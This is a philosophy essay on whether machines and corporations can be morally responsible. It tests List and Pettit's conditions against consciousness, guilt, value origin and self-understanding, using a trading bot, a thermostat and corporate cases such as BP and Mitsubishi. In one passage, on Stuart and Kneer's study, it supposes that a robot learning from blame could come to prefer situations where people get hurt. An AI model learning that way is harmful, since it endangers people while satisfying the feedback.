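One could drop the cut-offs and use the product or the lowest score as the degree of blame. The bot would then deserve some blame, though only 0.08 or 0.1 of the maximum. Even this small amount is a problem, because blame in Pettit's sense calls for an apology. The bot can't apologize at all, unlike the teenager, who can give a small apology for a small wrong.

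This suggests that the bot's score for judgment should be 0. The 0.1 reflects only the weak reading of judgment. On the strong reading, the bot has no judgment at all, because it can't take in objections. Someone has to choose between the two readings before a scale can measure how much judgment an agent has.

### More than one kind of responsibility

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers and began a major oil spill. Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, recalls that people in New Orleans, where he lived, were furious with BP but struggled to find a target for their anger. Many boycotted BP petrol stations, but BP had sold them years earlier, so the boycott mainly hurt small businesses.

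Shoemaker thinks this reveals a paradox. A company can be capable of doing something blameworthy, yet it seems to lack the capacities that would make it a fit target for angry blame. The puzzle arises when a company's procedures produce a wrongful decision that no individual member endorsed or deserves blame for. He is not talking about legal responsibility, such as BP's when it pleaded guilty to manslaughter and paid billions, or about anger at the chief executive, who is an ordinary human target.

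Shoemaker's solution is that responsibility comes in several kinds, a view he developed in *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015). An action is attributable to an agent if it expresses the agent's character, as a mean remark may express a mean streak. An agent is answerable for an action if the action reflects its judgment about what reasons it had, so that others can ask why it did this and not that. An agent is accountable for an action if the action shows how much regard the agent has for other people, and anger is a fitting response when that regard is too low. This sense of accountability is more demanding than Floridi and Sanders's. An agent that meets the conditions for only some of these kinds is on the margins of responsibility.

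If these are separate kinds of responsibility, BP can be blameworthy in one way without being a fit target for anger. Separating them also gives a different answer to the problem of degrees. Someone who is half responsible on a single scale deserves a weaker version of the usual response, whereas a marginal agent in Shoemaker's sense may deserve some responses in full and others not at all.

The philosopher Daniel Tigard has applied this kind of pluralism to machines. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), he draws on contemporary accounts of responsibility to argue that people can, in a workable sense, hold AI systems responsible. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021), he develops one part of this idea, proposing that engineers design some devices to recognise and respond to people's demands for answers. For instance, a robotic carer that has moved a patient's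 medicine could explain why when the patient asks.

These distinctions give little reason to hold the trading bot responsible. It has no character for its orders to express, unless following a list counts as having one. It can't answer for its rules, and its orders show neither good nor ill regard for the sellers. A device that met Tigard's standard would come closer to being answerable, though it matters whether its answers address objections. If the patient replies that she can't reach the new shelf and the carer only repeats its explanation, it has given her information without addressing her objection.

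Pluralism could still help List and Pettit with more capable machines. Their conditions mention judgment and control but not anger or regard for others, so they look more like conditions for answerability than for accountability in Shoemaker's sense. List and Pettit could therefore accept that a future machine was answerable but deny that it was appropriate to resent it. But they would have to say the same of companies that meet the conditions in the same way. A ferry company might have to explain and correct its decisions, but it would be inappropriate for the families to resent it. Pettit also wants the company to apologise.

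### Whom people blame

Philosophers often say that blaming a robot would be absurd. To find out whether other people agree, Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked 513 Americans about a case in which Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Each participant read that Jarvis was either an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence that could make its own decisions.

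The story also varied in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether anyone was harmed. Either a dry season left many people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered. Each participant read one of the twelve resulting versions, then rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it.

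In Stuart and Kneer's preprint, people blamed the company about as much as the human, and the robot somewhat less. Stuart and Kneer had predicted that people would blame the human most, the company less and the robot least. Whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot mattered far less than what Jarvis knew. With the effects of the other factors set aside, knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame, and the type of agent for about 4%. For wrongness, the figures were about 19% and 0.1%.

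Stuart and Kneer tested whether people meant only figuratively that the robot "knew". They showed the story again and asked participants how far they agreed that Jarvis knew, "knew" in inverted commas, had information, or was aware that the groundwater would be polluted. Participants didn't favour the more cautious wordings for the robot any more than for the human or the company.

These results support List and Pettit's view that blaming a company is a normal practice, but they are weaker evidence about machines. Participants read that the robot could make its own decisions and, in half the versions, that it knew about the pollution, so the study did not test whether they would blame something as simple as a thermostat. They also were not asked whether the robot could judge that polluting the water was wrong. And, as Stuart and Kneer acknowledge, people can be mistaken when they blame machines.

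We also can't tell from the study whether people think of a robot's responsibility as a matter of degree. A middling average could mean that most participants gave the robot a moderate amount of blame, or that some gave it a lot and others none. *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) provides better evidence for degrees, from a related experiment that also involved a risky fertiliser. The more sophisticated an AI system seemed, the more participants credited it with mental states and the more they blamed it.

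In the Jarvis study, participants blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when it did no harm, a result Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. The effect may not be reliable, because each version had only about 43 participants, and the difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078). Whenever the pollution did harm, however, participants blamed the robot clearly less than they blamed the human or the company.

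Stuart and Kneer suggest that when people have fallen ill, participants look for a human who is really responsible, and that they see less need to do so when nobody has fallen ill. They also suggest that people may use blame to teach, wanting the robot to be more careful after a near miss but preferring to correct the person behind it after a disaster.

If the effect is real, it is a problem for anyone who hopes to make machines responsible by treating them as responsible, as parents do with children. Stuart and Kneer expect robots to use people's blame as feedback. A robot blamed more for harmless risks than for harmful ones could learn to prefer situations in which people are more likely to get hurt.

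## Consciousness, moral emotion and origin as added conditions, tried on the corporation

A trading bot isn't conscious, feels no guilt and has only the aims its makers gave it. Any of these facts might explain why blaming it seems absurd, and each suggests a condition to add to List and Pettit's. Perhaps a responsible agent must be conscious, be capable of emotions such as guilt, or have acquired its values in the right way.

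All three amendments look likely to exclude the machines discussed so far. But an amendment that also excluded well-organised companies would defeat the purpose of List and Pettit's theory. An amendment also needs a justification other than keeping machines out, since otherwise the condition "is not a machine" would be enough. The simple machines already fail the strong reading of judgment because nobody can reason with them, so the amendments matter mainly to people who keep the weak reading, or who would refuse to blame even a machine that could answer objections.

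### Consciousness

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a conscious person but has no experiences. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) uses this idea to ask whether something could be a moral agent without being sentient, or able to feel. She thinks not, and calls algorithms a kind of functional moral zombie.

Véliz argues that one has to know from experience what pain is to understand what it means to inflict it. She also holds that whatever can't feel can't value anything, and that whatever values nothing can't act for moral reasons. In an algorithm that feels nothing, "values" can at most be items on a list, perhaps with a number for the weight of each. The recommender with a penalty for hostility fits this description very well, since all it does in response to insults is subtract 0.30.

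The objection that a machine's values are only items on a list also seems to fit a company. A ferry company may have a code of conduct that puts safety first and a budget that sets how much it will spend on safety, but it has never been cold or frightened. If the machine's values are only items on a list, it is hard to see what more the company's could be. List and Pettit can't accept this result, because they argue that companies can be blamed, though it may suit somebody who already doubts that.

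One could argue that a company has moral emotions that its members experience for it. Stephanie Collins makes a proposal of this kind, which Leffler discusses in *Zombies Incorporated*. Leffler objects that these would then be human emotions and should matter as much as any others, so it would be seriously wrong to frighten or humiliate a company by punishing it too harshly. Hardly anyone believes that. People do worry about how a heavy fine will affect the staff, but out of concern for the staff themselves rather than the company.

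Leffler's own argument concerns what people owe to companies, and it opposes some philosophers' suggestion that companies deserve moral consideration much as human beings do. Leffler imagines a president who has to settle a dispute over a 5% wage rise. The employees want to live better and the companies want to invest. In the example, either decision would satisfy the same amount of desire and have no other important effects. Leffler thinks it obvious that the employees' desires matter more. Leffler also argues that a government may close or break up a coal company that pollutes too much and spreads misinformation about the climate, but may not kill or mutilate a person who does the same damage. Leffler concludes that companies are not the same type of agent as human beings, and explains the difference by their lack of experience, saying that they only mimic agents with minds.

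Leffler says that the argument leaves the status of companies as moral agents "mostly untouched". A company might have functional counterparts of whatever abilities responsibility requires, and so deserve praise or blame without experiencing anything. Leffler doubts that actual companies always have these abilities. When a company lacks them, people can still blame it "bluffingly", as parents do with young children, in the hope that it will do better.

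Leffler is probably right to separate the question of how others may treat something from the question of whether it must answer for how it treats others. Whether it can feel obviously affects the first, but much less obviously the second. If the questions are separate, consciousness is no longer a condition of responsibility, and a machine with the same functional abilities as a company would deserve blame too. Bluffing doesn't restore the difference between the company and the machine, because it doesn't require fitness for blame. Leffler notes that people even blame tables when they stub their toes on them.

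Véliz's point about pain has some force, since a torturer who had never felt pain might not fully understand what was wrong with torture. But much of the wrong that banks and bots can do involves no pain. A shareholder who sells to the bot just before the takeover becomes public may never notice the loss, and one can understand that the bank took unfair advantage without knowing what pain is like. So the argument depends on the broader claim that valuing anything requires feeling. Someone could reply that a bank values fair dealing if it gives up profits for it, defends it to critics and rewrites its rules when they fail to secure it. Véliz would presumably say that a zombie could do all of this. She would be right, but someone who thinks companies can have values will conclude that some zombies can too.

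Simon Courtenage, who has compared the responsibility of machines with that of collectives, rejects the consciousness requirement. He first points out that young children and people with dementia are conscious but not responsible. That shows only that consciousness isn't enough for responsibility, which Véliz need not deny. He also points out that people boycott companies that pollute rivers, while knowing that the companies feel nothing. This is better evidence, though a sceptic will say that the boycotters are confused or are really angry with the directors. Jen Semler has argued more directly that moral agency does not require consciousness.

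### Guilt and apology

A narrower proposal requires a responsible agent to be capable of reactive attitudes, the emotions involved in holding people responsible, such as resentment, guilt and gratitude. LeBar (2019), in *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes*, starts from theories that explain morality in terms of what particular people owe each other. A man who hits his neighbour breaks a moral rule, but he also wrongs the neighbour, who, in resenting him, treats him as able to recognise the complaint. On these theories, a full member of the moral community must be able both to have reactive attitudes and to be their target.

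LeBar tests this on an apology. Mitsubishi forced James Murphy, an American prisoner of war, to work in one of its copper mines in 1944 and 1945. The prisoners had two hours of heat a day, and many died of pneumonia. In 2009 the Japanese ambassador to the United States offered a general apology to prisoners of war, among others, and Murphy and other former prisoners turned their backs and left the room. In 2015 seven Mitsubishi executives met him privately in Los Angeles, apologised for the specific ways the company had mistreated the prisoners, and bowed. Murphy said he hadn't expected them to put so much feeling into it.

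For LeBar, this feeling is a large part of why the apology succeeded. But a company can't bow or feel remorse. If full membership in the moral community requires reactive attitudes, it is unclear how Mitsubishi itself, as distinct from its executives, can qualify. LeBar doesn't want to solve the problem by making companies second-class members, because the same reasoning might later be used to demote human beings with limited emotions.

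Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, consider the view that full moral agency requires guilt and indignation, and that employees' feelings can't meet the requirement because the company needs attitudes of its own. They reply that a company can have these attitudes in a functional sense. If a company's state counts as a belief because of the role it plays, another state can count as guilt for the same reason. After a sinking, for example, a ferry company might accept that it had wronged its passengers, discuss the disaster at every board meeting, compensate the families before any court told it to, and give up profitable sailings to prevent another. Mitchell Haney has objected that accounts of this type leave out what guilt feels like. As LeBar reports, Björnsson and Hess respond in effect that it is hard to see why the feeling should matter if all the functional effects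 are present.

Some readers will object that if functionalism implies that a shipping company can feel guilty, then functionalism is false. List and Pettit can't easily agree, since they rely on a functional view to credit companies with beliefs and goals. They could treat emotions as an exception, on the ground that guilt has to hurt, whereas a belief need not feel like anything. But then no company could feel guilty, and if responsibility required guilt, no company could be responsible.

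LeBar has more specific doubts. Björnsson and Hess illustrate corporate indignation with a company's response to a threat from a competitor, but people also feel indignant about wrongs that don't affect them, as the philosopher R. Jay Wallace does about Robert Mugabe's rule in Zimbabwe. LeBar finds a corporate equivalent difficult to imagine, but it doesn't seem so difficult. A travel company might stop selling tickets for a ferry line that had drowned another company's customers, publish its reasons, and refuse to deal with the line again until it had made amends. LeBar's doubt about apology is harder to answer. Following Shoemaker, he thinks victims want remorse, a pained recognition of how one's act looked to the person who suffered it, and he doubts that anything could have taken its place at the meeting with Murphy.

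LeBar's own solution borrows an idea from Peter French. The executives had not been at Mitsubishi during the war, so their bows would have been odd as personal expressions of guilt. LeBar suggests that their remorse counted as the company's because Mitsubishi had authorised them, through its usual procedures, to express it. On this view, a company can be a full member of the moral community, but only because human beings have the required emotions on its behalf.

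The trading bot fails this version of the condition, since no human beings belong to it. The bank could send an executive to apologise for what the bot did, but the apology would be the bank's, because the bot has no procedure for authorising anyone to speak for it. LeBar doesn't rule out every machine. In a footnote he considers Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who seems capable of empathy. He accepts that a machine like that might one day change people's attitudes, though he says nobody yet understands how it would work. So even LeBar's demand for flesh and blood may be provisional.

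A machine can meet the functional version more easily. Suppose the bank adds a routine so that, whenever a forbidden trade gets past the filter, the bot repays the sellers, lowers its trading limits for a month and emails an apology. This reproduces several of the effects of guilt, but nobody would think the bot was sorry. Björnsson and Hess could exclude the bot by requiring it to recognise that it wronged the sellers. But on the strong reading, judging right and wrong already includes this recognition, so functional guilt would then add very little to List and Pettit's conditions.

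Murphy's case also shows more about apologies than about responsibility. Mitsubishi was to blame for seventy years before anybody expressed remorse to him, and it would still have been to blame if the seven executives had never done so. Pettit says a wrongdoer owes its victims at least an apology, but he doesn't say the apology must come with a particular feeling. A letter that admits a specific wrong and announces what the company has changed is still an apology, though a colder one than Murphy received.

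### Where the values came from

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that even robots that were conscious, had emotions and could reflect critically on their values might not be responsible, because somebody engineered these abilities. This argument avoids the reply that engineers could later build in whatever ability a philosopher says robots lack.

They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who holds that an agent's autonomy depends partly on its past. In his best-known example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented, but after years of reflection she prefers a more varied life. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and install Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele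 says Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although the two are now psychologically alike in every relevant respect.

On his account, a value isn't authentically an agent's own if it is compelled. Roughly, a value is compelled if the agent's psychology prevents it from giving the value up and the agent did not arrange this itself. The account also covers agents that never had any other values, such as a person whom a devil creates with fixed values. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in this position. Even a robot that learns needs a goal to learn towards, such as maximising a reward function, and it can't get rid of that goal.

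This excludes the chess engine, which can't stop trying to win, and the trading bot, which can't stop preferring larger gains. But it also threatens to exclude human beings, since most parents didn't choose to love their children and couldn't stop if they tried. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that outside causes undermine autonomy only when they resemble manipulation. However, they also say that a compelled value need not come from an agent, so they can't distinguish robots from parents just by saying that engineers have intentions and evolution doesn't.

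Another of their examples suggests a better criterion. They describe a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary, then grows uneasy about the killing, questions his aims and ends up a peace activist. His upbringing was extremely controlling, but he was able to reject what it taught him. They doubt one could even tell this story about a robot. If that is the difference, it depends on what the robot can do now rather than on who built it. A robot that did come to reject its makers' aims would have the same claim to responsibility as the mercenary.

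Like machines, companies have makers, who choose their purpose, write their articles of association and set their first policies. Courtenage compares the design of any artificial agent to what the philosopher Robert Kane calls covert nonconstraining control, in which people do what they want but someone else has secretly planted those wants. He distinguishes this from limiting someone's options. If a manipulator blocks every option except different ways of harming someone, a person who freely chooses one of them can still be responsible, but not if the manipulator has made the person unable to intend anything else. Courtenage thinks a design both limits options and plants aims, so companies and machines both initially have an excuse from responsibility.

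Courtenage thinks companies lose the excuse of manipulation because of their human members, whose wills the founders did not design. A board can adopt an environmental policy because its directors have come to care about the environment. Manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total, and in a company it isn't. Machines have users and developers, but these people aren't parts of the machine. A machine may rewrite its own code, but according to him it can only do so by standards that trace back to the original design. He makes one exception, for a robot built with the very general aim of making people happy by being happy itself, and left to learn how. This design might leave the robot free enough to be responsible, though he doesn't say how weak a design has to be. That gap matters for trained models because their makers don't choose each of the models' values.

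Hakli and Mäkelä draw nearly the opposite conclusion about companies. They argue that members give a group its purpose and its way of deciding, and that it can act only through what they do. Even when a group's view differs from its members' views, it does so because the members designed it to work that way. The members therefore stay in control, and it would be unfair to blame the group in its own right. A robot can at least reach a point where it acts without continuous human control, but Hakli and Mäkelä still rule it out because of its history. Since they rule out companies for lack of independence, their view excludes the companies that List and Pettit set out to include.

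### Listening through members

Courtenage's defence of companies resembles the suggestion that a company is conversable only because its members are. List's reply to that suggestion was that only the conversability of the whole matters, and the same reply applies to Courtenage's defence.

The brokerage described earlier takes its rules from a parent company, and nobody inside it, not even a director, can question them. Yet every clerk and director has a will that the founders did not design. Courtenage says that this freedom restores a company's responsibility, and that the power to revise policies is only one of its effects. But this brokerage can't do anything with a customer's objection. On his account, a machine would still have an excuse even if it took up the objection, found that the rule no longer served its purpose and changed it. Courtenage requires a company to have the right structure,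 so he could reply that the brokerage lacks it. But that makes the structure decisive, and a machine could have the same structure.

The disagreement is clearest in a case of gradual replacement. Suppose the ferry company replaces its directors and staff one at a time with software that takes up safety complaints just as well as they did and changes the timetable when passengers are right. For List, the company stays conversable throughout. For Courtenage, unless the software's design is weak enough, the company stops being responsible when the last human leaves, because its will is then entirely a product of design. It is hard to see why a passenger who was right to blame the company on Monday should stop on Tuesday because a director retired. Such software may be impossible to build, but that would make the example unrealistic without giving human members a role of their own in the conditions.

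Mele could insist that the history still matters, since Beth can discuss her work as well as Ann can. His example is persuasive about whether Beth's way of life is really hers, but less so about blame. If Beth steals a student's results to publish another paper a year after the brainwashing, and understands the student's objection, the student has a fair complaint against her. The dean deserves blame for what he did to Beth, and perhaps some for the theft, but it isn't obvious that Beth deserves none.

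### Whether corporations are the right model

Human members are also central to the case against using corporations as a model for AI, a comparison legal writers have often made. Gabriel Hallevy, for instance, argues that since criminal law already applies to corporations, which are abstract, it would be unreasonable to exclude AI systems, which imitate human attributes much better. Bhargava and Velasquez reply in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* that corporations consist of people and can act only through them, whereas neither is true of AI systems.

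Bhargava and Velasquez give the example of a program that approves mortgages by racist criteria. If its racist programmer reforms, the program goes on applying them. But if all the members of a racist organisation reform, they will begin to remove its racist policies, and so the organisation will change too. Bhargava and Velasquez are right that a program has no members who could respond to blame. List and Pettit's developmental rationale therefore doesn't extend to it. Pretending that a program is responsible wouldn't improve it, though the same bluff might improve a company.

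They also argue that companies nearly always have an excuse. If the people who carried out a wrongful act are themselves responsible for it, the company could only do what they made it do, like someone whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered. But the neuroscientist is an outsider, whereas a company's members are parts of it, as neurons are parts of a person, and a burglar isn't excused on the grounds that his neurons caused the burglary.

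Bhargava and Velasquez see a different problem. When employees cause harm and no individual is responsible for it, the company's bad intentions may not have produced the harm. They imagine a mafia boss who plans to murder a rival at a wedding. Before he can act, his toddler picks up a loaded gun, mistakes it for a toy, and shoots the rival dead. The boss wanted this death, but he didn't commit murder, because his intention did not produce it. They say defenders of corporate responsibility have described a "corporation in a vat", with attitudes that never connect to what happens in the world.

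This is a fair demand, but companies can often meet it. If a ferry company adopts a timetable that leaves no time to check the doors, and the crew sail without checking to keep to it, the company's policy led to the act in an ordinary way. Bhargava and Velasquez object that a company can't really order its members to do things when the order consists of their own attitudes. But in most companies, different people set policy and carry it out, as when directors approve a timetable that sailors follow.

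They also complain that theories of corporate responsibility leave no room for excuses, so that BP would be to blame for an oil spill even if a foreign government's mole had caused it. But List and Pettit's theory would excuse BP if the company had no way of finding out about the mole, because it would then lack the evidence that the judgment condition requires.

The overgeneration argument would survive even if Bhargava and Velasquez's argument succeeded completely. They target people who reason by analogy from companies to machines, and they suggest that it may be easier to argue for machine responsibility directly. The overgeneration argument is already direct, because it applies List and Pettit's general conditions to a machine without first comparing the machine to a company. List and Pettit also can't use the contrast between companies and machines to add a condition that responsible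 agents must act through people, because by Bhargava and Velasquez's reasoning, acting through people is what excuses companies.

Last, they ask what it would mean to hold a self-driving car responsible for a death, and whether anyone should punish it by installing a virus. Blame usually hurts. When a court punishes a company, somebody feels it, usually the shareholders, but nobody feels it when someone punishes a machine. The company itself doesn't feel it either, though. If a regulator fines the bank for its bot's trades, the same shareholders lose money as when it fines the bank for a board decision.

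## Self-understanding and moral understanding as added conditions

Consciousness, emotion and origin don't separate well-organised companies from machines, but understanding might. The trading bot doesn't understand that it is the one blocking an order, or why letting the order through would be wrong, whereas a bank's directors can discuss both. Requiring a responsible agent to understand itself, or morality, might therefore exclude the bot but not the bank.

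### Four meanings of self-understanding

Four different things could count as self-understanding, and an agent can have one without the others. Suppose a nurse promises a colleague that she will check on a patient at midnight. She may know her present state, such as that she is tired. She may know her dispositions, such as that she tends to forget things late in a shift. She may take herself to be bound by the promise, and so treat it as a reason not to go home early. And if the colleague later writes on the ward's whiteboard that whoever promised to check on bed four hasn't done it, she may recognise that the message is meant for her.

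A thermostat can have a model of its own state. McCarthy's heating system couldn't detect that it had failed to shut off the hot water, but a controller that compares its commands with the pipe's temperature can display a fault code when a valve sticks. With a second sensor, the thermostat on the neonatal ward could detect that a lamp was warming the first, mark its reading as unreliable and alert an engineer. This would make the thermostat safer but wouldn't give anyone more reason to blame it.

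The self-diagnosing thermostat still fails the judgment condition, so it isn't a full counterexample. But engineers could add the same kind of routine to the trading bot, which meets all three of List and Pettit's conditions on the weak reading of judgment. A bot that checks whether its restricted list has loaded, and stops trading if it hasn't, also has a model of its own state. If self-understanding requires no more than this, adding it as a condition doesn't exclude the bot on the weak reading.

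Knowledge of one's own dispositions is no better as a test. The bank could run the bot on last year's orders and store the results, and the bot could then report how often it blocks orders of a given kind. People often lack such knowledge about themselves. A manager may sincerely believe that he is patient and still shout at his staff every week, and the staff don't blame him any less. Ignorance of a disposition does sometimes excuse, as when a driver has her first epileptic seizure at the wheel, but the judgment condition already covers that case because it requires evidence.

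That leaves taking oneself to be bound and recognising oneself as the one addressed. Pettit's account of conversability involves both.

### An agent that can give its word

List and Pettit hold that whether something is a person depends on how it can perform, regardless of what it is made of. *Groups with minds of their own making* explains that the relevant performance is speaking for oneself, which means expressing one's attitudes in a way that entitles others to complain if one doesn't live up to them. Pettit calls this personhood in a functional sense and says it doesn't bring moral status. He finds a precedent in Pope Innocent IV, who in 1246 described corporate bodies as fabricated persons. Such a body had no soul, so the Church couldn't excommunicate it, but lawyers argued that it could still be responsible in law.

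An agent that avows or promises gives up excuses that it would keep if it merely reported its attitudes. Agents have good reason to accept this risk. Pettit notes in the lecture handout *Minds that speak form commitments and community* that people who merely report their attitudes are unconvincing, because the excuses open to them mean they risk little by speaking. A lender, for example, will not rely on a borrower who says only that he seems to intend to repay.

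Taking the risk makes sense only if one has some control over whether one's attitudes will match one's words. On Pettit's account, people get this control by checking their beliefs for consistency, looking for evidence, and managing themselves, as when someone who has promised to stop drinking avoids the pub.

Many commitments can be made without stating them. Pettit says that when everyone knows that others expect them not to use violence or deceive, anyone who says nothing to cancel that expectation is bound by it. So a ferry company can't escape blame for drowning its passengers by saying that it never promised not to.

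Pettit also uses conversability to explain how blame differs from training. An owner can train a dog with rewards and scolding, but a woman who found out her boss was conditioning her this way would resent it, and might do the opposite of what he wanted. Her boss can appeal to reasons openly, because this treats her as someone who can be persuaded. This gives Pettit a reply to Gogoshin's view that blame works much as conditioning does.

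The requirement that an agent take itself to be bound should be only that the agent can treat a commitment as a reason. If agents had to accept their commitments, the requirement would excuse swindlers who sign contracts they never mean to keep, and they clearly deserve blame. Pettit's account allows for the weaker requirement. When an agent's deeds don't match its words, others may doubt that it can honour its words at all, but more often they assume that it can and rebuke it for failing to.

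The agent must also recognise which commitments are its own. Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that groups which avow purposes have to reason as groups, and that this makes them persons as well as agents. He adds that they have to think in terms of "we". A man could learn that somebody called PP holds two beliefs that together imply a third. He would have no reason to change his mind until he realised that he was PP. Similarly, directors may know that a company has promised the regulator two inspections a week, but the promise affects their plans only if they recognise that the company is theirs.

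Philosophers disagree about how far agency depends on such first-person thoughts. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) cites Sebastián, who argues that moral agents need these thoughts in order to be aware of their own actions. It also cites Cappelen and Dever, who argue that companies can act without them. Both claims could be true, because an agent may be able to act without being able to answer for what it did. To answer a complaint, a company needs at least some way to get it to people who can change what the company does and who treat it as a complaint about their own company.

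### How a company gives its word

Companies can do all of this through their organisation. A ferry company can make promises through its spokespersons. It can also state a policy that no ship sails before somebody has checked the doors, and passengers and crew can then hold it to that policy. If a new timetable leaves no time for the check, a board that compares its decisions with its earlier commitments can notice the conflict and change the timetable. Pettit points out that companies depend on words more than people do. A person has many attitudes that nobody has put into words, but a company typically forms its attitudes when its members agree to a statement.

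One of two excuses Pettit considers is that a company can't judge whether selling toxic food is wrong. He replies that a company that said this would contradict itself, because it would need the concepts of right and wrong to make the claim. But this reply works only against something that can already make claims of its own, so it can't be a general test of who has those concepts. The bank could program its bot to print "This system cannot judge right and wrong", and the sentence would be true.

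The company might instead say that it can judge but can't make its employees comply. Pettit answers that most companies have the resources to set up the necessary supervision, and that a company able to give itself an ability can't use the lack of it as an excuse for long. It may need more time after the first or second failure, but not after that. This is a better answer to the ferry company case than saying that its disorganisation made it blameless. If the directors could have created a procedure for safety complaints in any of the years before the sinking, the company could have made itself able to listen. The brokerage whose parent company writes all its rules could not have done this, and neither could the trading bot.

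*Groups with minds of their own making* objects that Pettit's account leaves out the most important commitment speakers make. When Per tells somebody that Oslo is south of Bergen, his listener can ask him for reasons to think this is true. On Pettit's account, the paper argues, Per is answerable only for whether he really believes it. That may suit companies, since their spokespersons often present an official portrait of the company, but people normally expect more from one another in conversation.

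The objection matters for machines too, because the bot could publish "I do not buy restricted shares" and live up to it more reliably than most banks. The bot would pass if being held to one's word only meant matching it. To exclude the bot, Pettit has to require agents to defend what they say as well as live up to it. He can accept this, since he says that conversable agents let others see that they form their attitudes based on relevant reasons. Companies can also meet the stricter requirement, but they need more than a press office that keeps their statements consistent with their conduct. The people who hear a challenge to the door policy must be able to discuss whether the policy is safe.

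The same paper also objects that, on Pettit's account, a person supervises her own mind from a distance, reviewing the evidence and then waiting for a belief to form. It prefers Richard Moran's view, on which someone who concludes that a claim is true thereby believes it. Members of a company stand at a distance from its views, because each can only try to influence the vote. But the company itself need not, because once the board has validly resolved that somebody must check the doors, nobody has to wait and see whether the company believes it.

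### Hess on Kantian agency

Kendy Hess argues that companies can meet an even higher standard. In *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018), she considers three increasingly demanding accounts of moral agency in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, who held that morality consists of principles that rational agents give themselves. She concludes that companies can satisfy all three without being conscious.

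The least demanding account requires an agent to act on principles that everyone could follow and to treat people as ends, not merely as means. A ferry company could do this by refusing to endanger its passengers to save time. The next account requires the agent to give itself such principles. The company could do this by debating and adopting the rule about the doors, instead of taking it from a regulator. The most demanding account requires the agent to act out of respect for the moral law, so the company would have to follow the rule because breaking it would be wrong.

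The trading bot shows why the higher levels matter. Everyone could follow rule 14, and the bot follows it perfectly, so it seems to meet at least part of the least demanding account. It doesn't meet the next one, because the bank gave it the rule. Respect for the moral law is harder to test. The bot keeps its rule even when breaking it would be profitable, because its filter ignores the expected gain, so the same behavior in a company would be weak evidence of respect. Better evidence would be a company that also stopped a practice no rule mentioned, because somebody had persuaded its board that the practice was wrong.

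A sceptic can reply that this describes only the outward signs of respect. For Kant, respect is also a feeling, though one that reason produces. Hess's conclusion therefore depends on whether the role respect plays in decisions is enough without the feeling. The dispute over corporate guilt was about the same issue.

### Semler's four capacities

Semler's argument uses a robot instead of companies. She imagines engineers who can give it any ability except consciousness, and asks whether they could make it a moral agent. She defines a moral agent roughly as something that can act from moral reasons and be responsible for what it does, and she considers four capacities the robot would need to be one.

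The robot must act intentionally, which takes beliefs, desires and intentions. A woman who takes her passport to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but this belief doesn't feel like anything to her. Semler argues that desires and intentions need not feel like anything either, since someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any sensation.

Toddlers act but lack moral concepts. Having moral concepts plausibly includes being able to tell moral norms, such as the rule against hitting, from conventional ones, such as the rule against wearing pyjamas to school. Semler thinks an agent can have even the concept of pain without ever having felt pain. It could know that people want to avoid pain, how pain affects their behaviour, and that causing it is bad. On Semler's view, this would be enough for the agent to know its obligations.

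Suppose Aleks can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would hurt nobody. To be responsive to moral reasons, he has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, count it as a reason against the quick route, and be able to change his route because of it. People often do these things with the help of feelings, but they can also do them on the basis of a description. Semler says that if we learned that somebody had made a series of flexible moral decisions without any influence from feelings, we wouldn't conclude that she was unresponsive to reasons.

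**Moral understanding.** Someone could follow a rulebook to recognise moral reasons, give them the right weight and act on them, without understanding any of it. Semler therefore also requires a set of abilities described by the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow another person's explanation, explain it in their own words, infer from the reason that the action is wrong, and give the reason when told that it is wrong. They can also draw both kinds of inference in similar cases. None of these abilities seems to require experience. Semler argues that people understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they can't imagine what its suffering is like.

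Semler's argument is weakest for moral understanding. The people in her examples lack a particular experience but have many others, and Véliz's argument requires only some acquaintance with pleasure and pain. Semler admits that nothing that now exists has moral understanding without any consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. Companies aren't an example either, because their members are conscious. She does shift the burden of proof, though. If a being with no feelings could explain exactly why it had wronged somebody and offered to make up for it, her opponents would have to say what it still didn't understand.

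### The four machines

The table applies Semler's list to the machines discussed so far.

| | Action | Moral concepts | Responsiveness to moral reasons | Moral understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat on the neonatal ward | A minimal kind at most | None | None | None |
| Chess engine | Compares options and pursues a goal | None | None, only to reasons for moves | None |
| Recommender with a penalty for hostility | Compares options and pursues a goal | Labels new posts as hostile | Detects hostility, but not as a reason | None |
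| Trading bot | Compares options and pursues a goal | Marks orders as forbidden | Changes its order when the list changes | None |

Whether any of them passes the test of action depends on what it takes to have a belief or an intention. Semler wants a more sophisticated kind of agency than the pursuit of goals, but her argument doesn't depend on a particular theory of belief. Under a generous theory such as Dennett's, the last three machines might have beliefs.

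The recommender comes closest to using a moral concept, because its language model can recognise hostility in posts it has never seen. But recognising hostility is different from understanding that it counts against showing a post, since engineers can use the model's labels to promote hostile posts.

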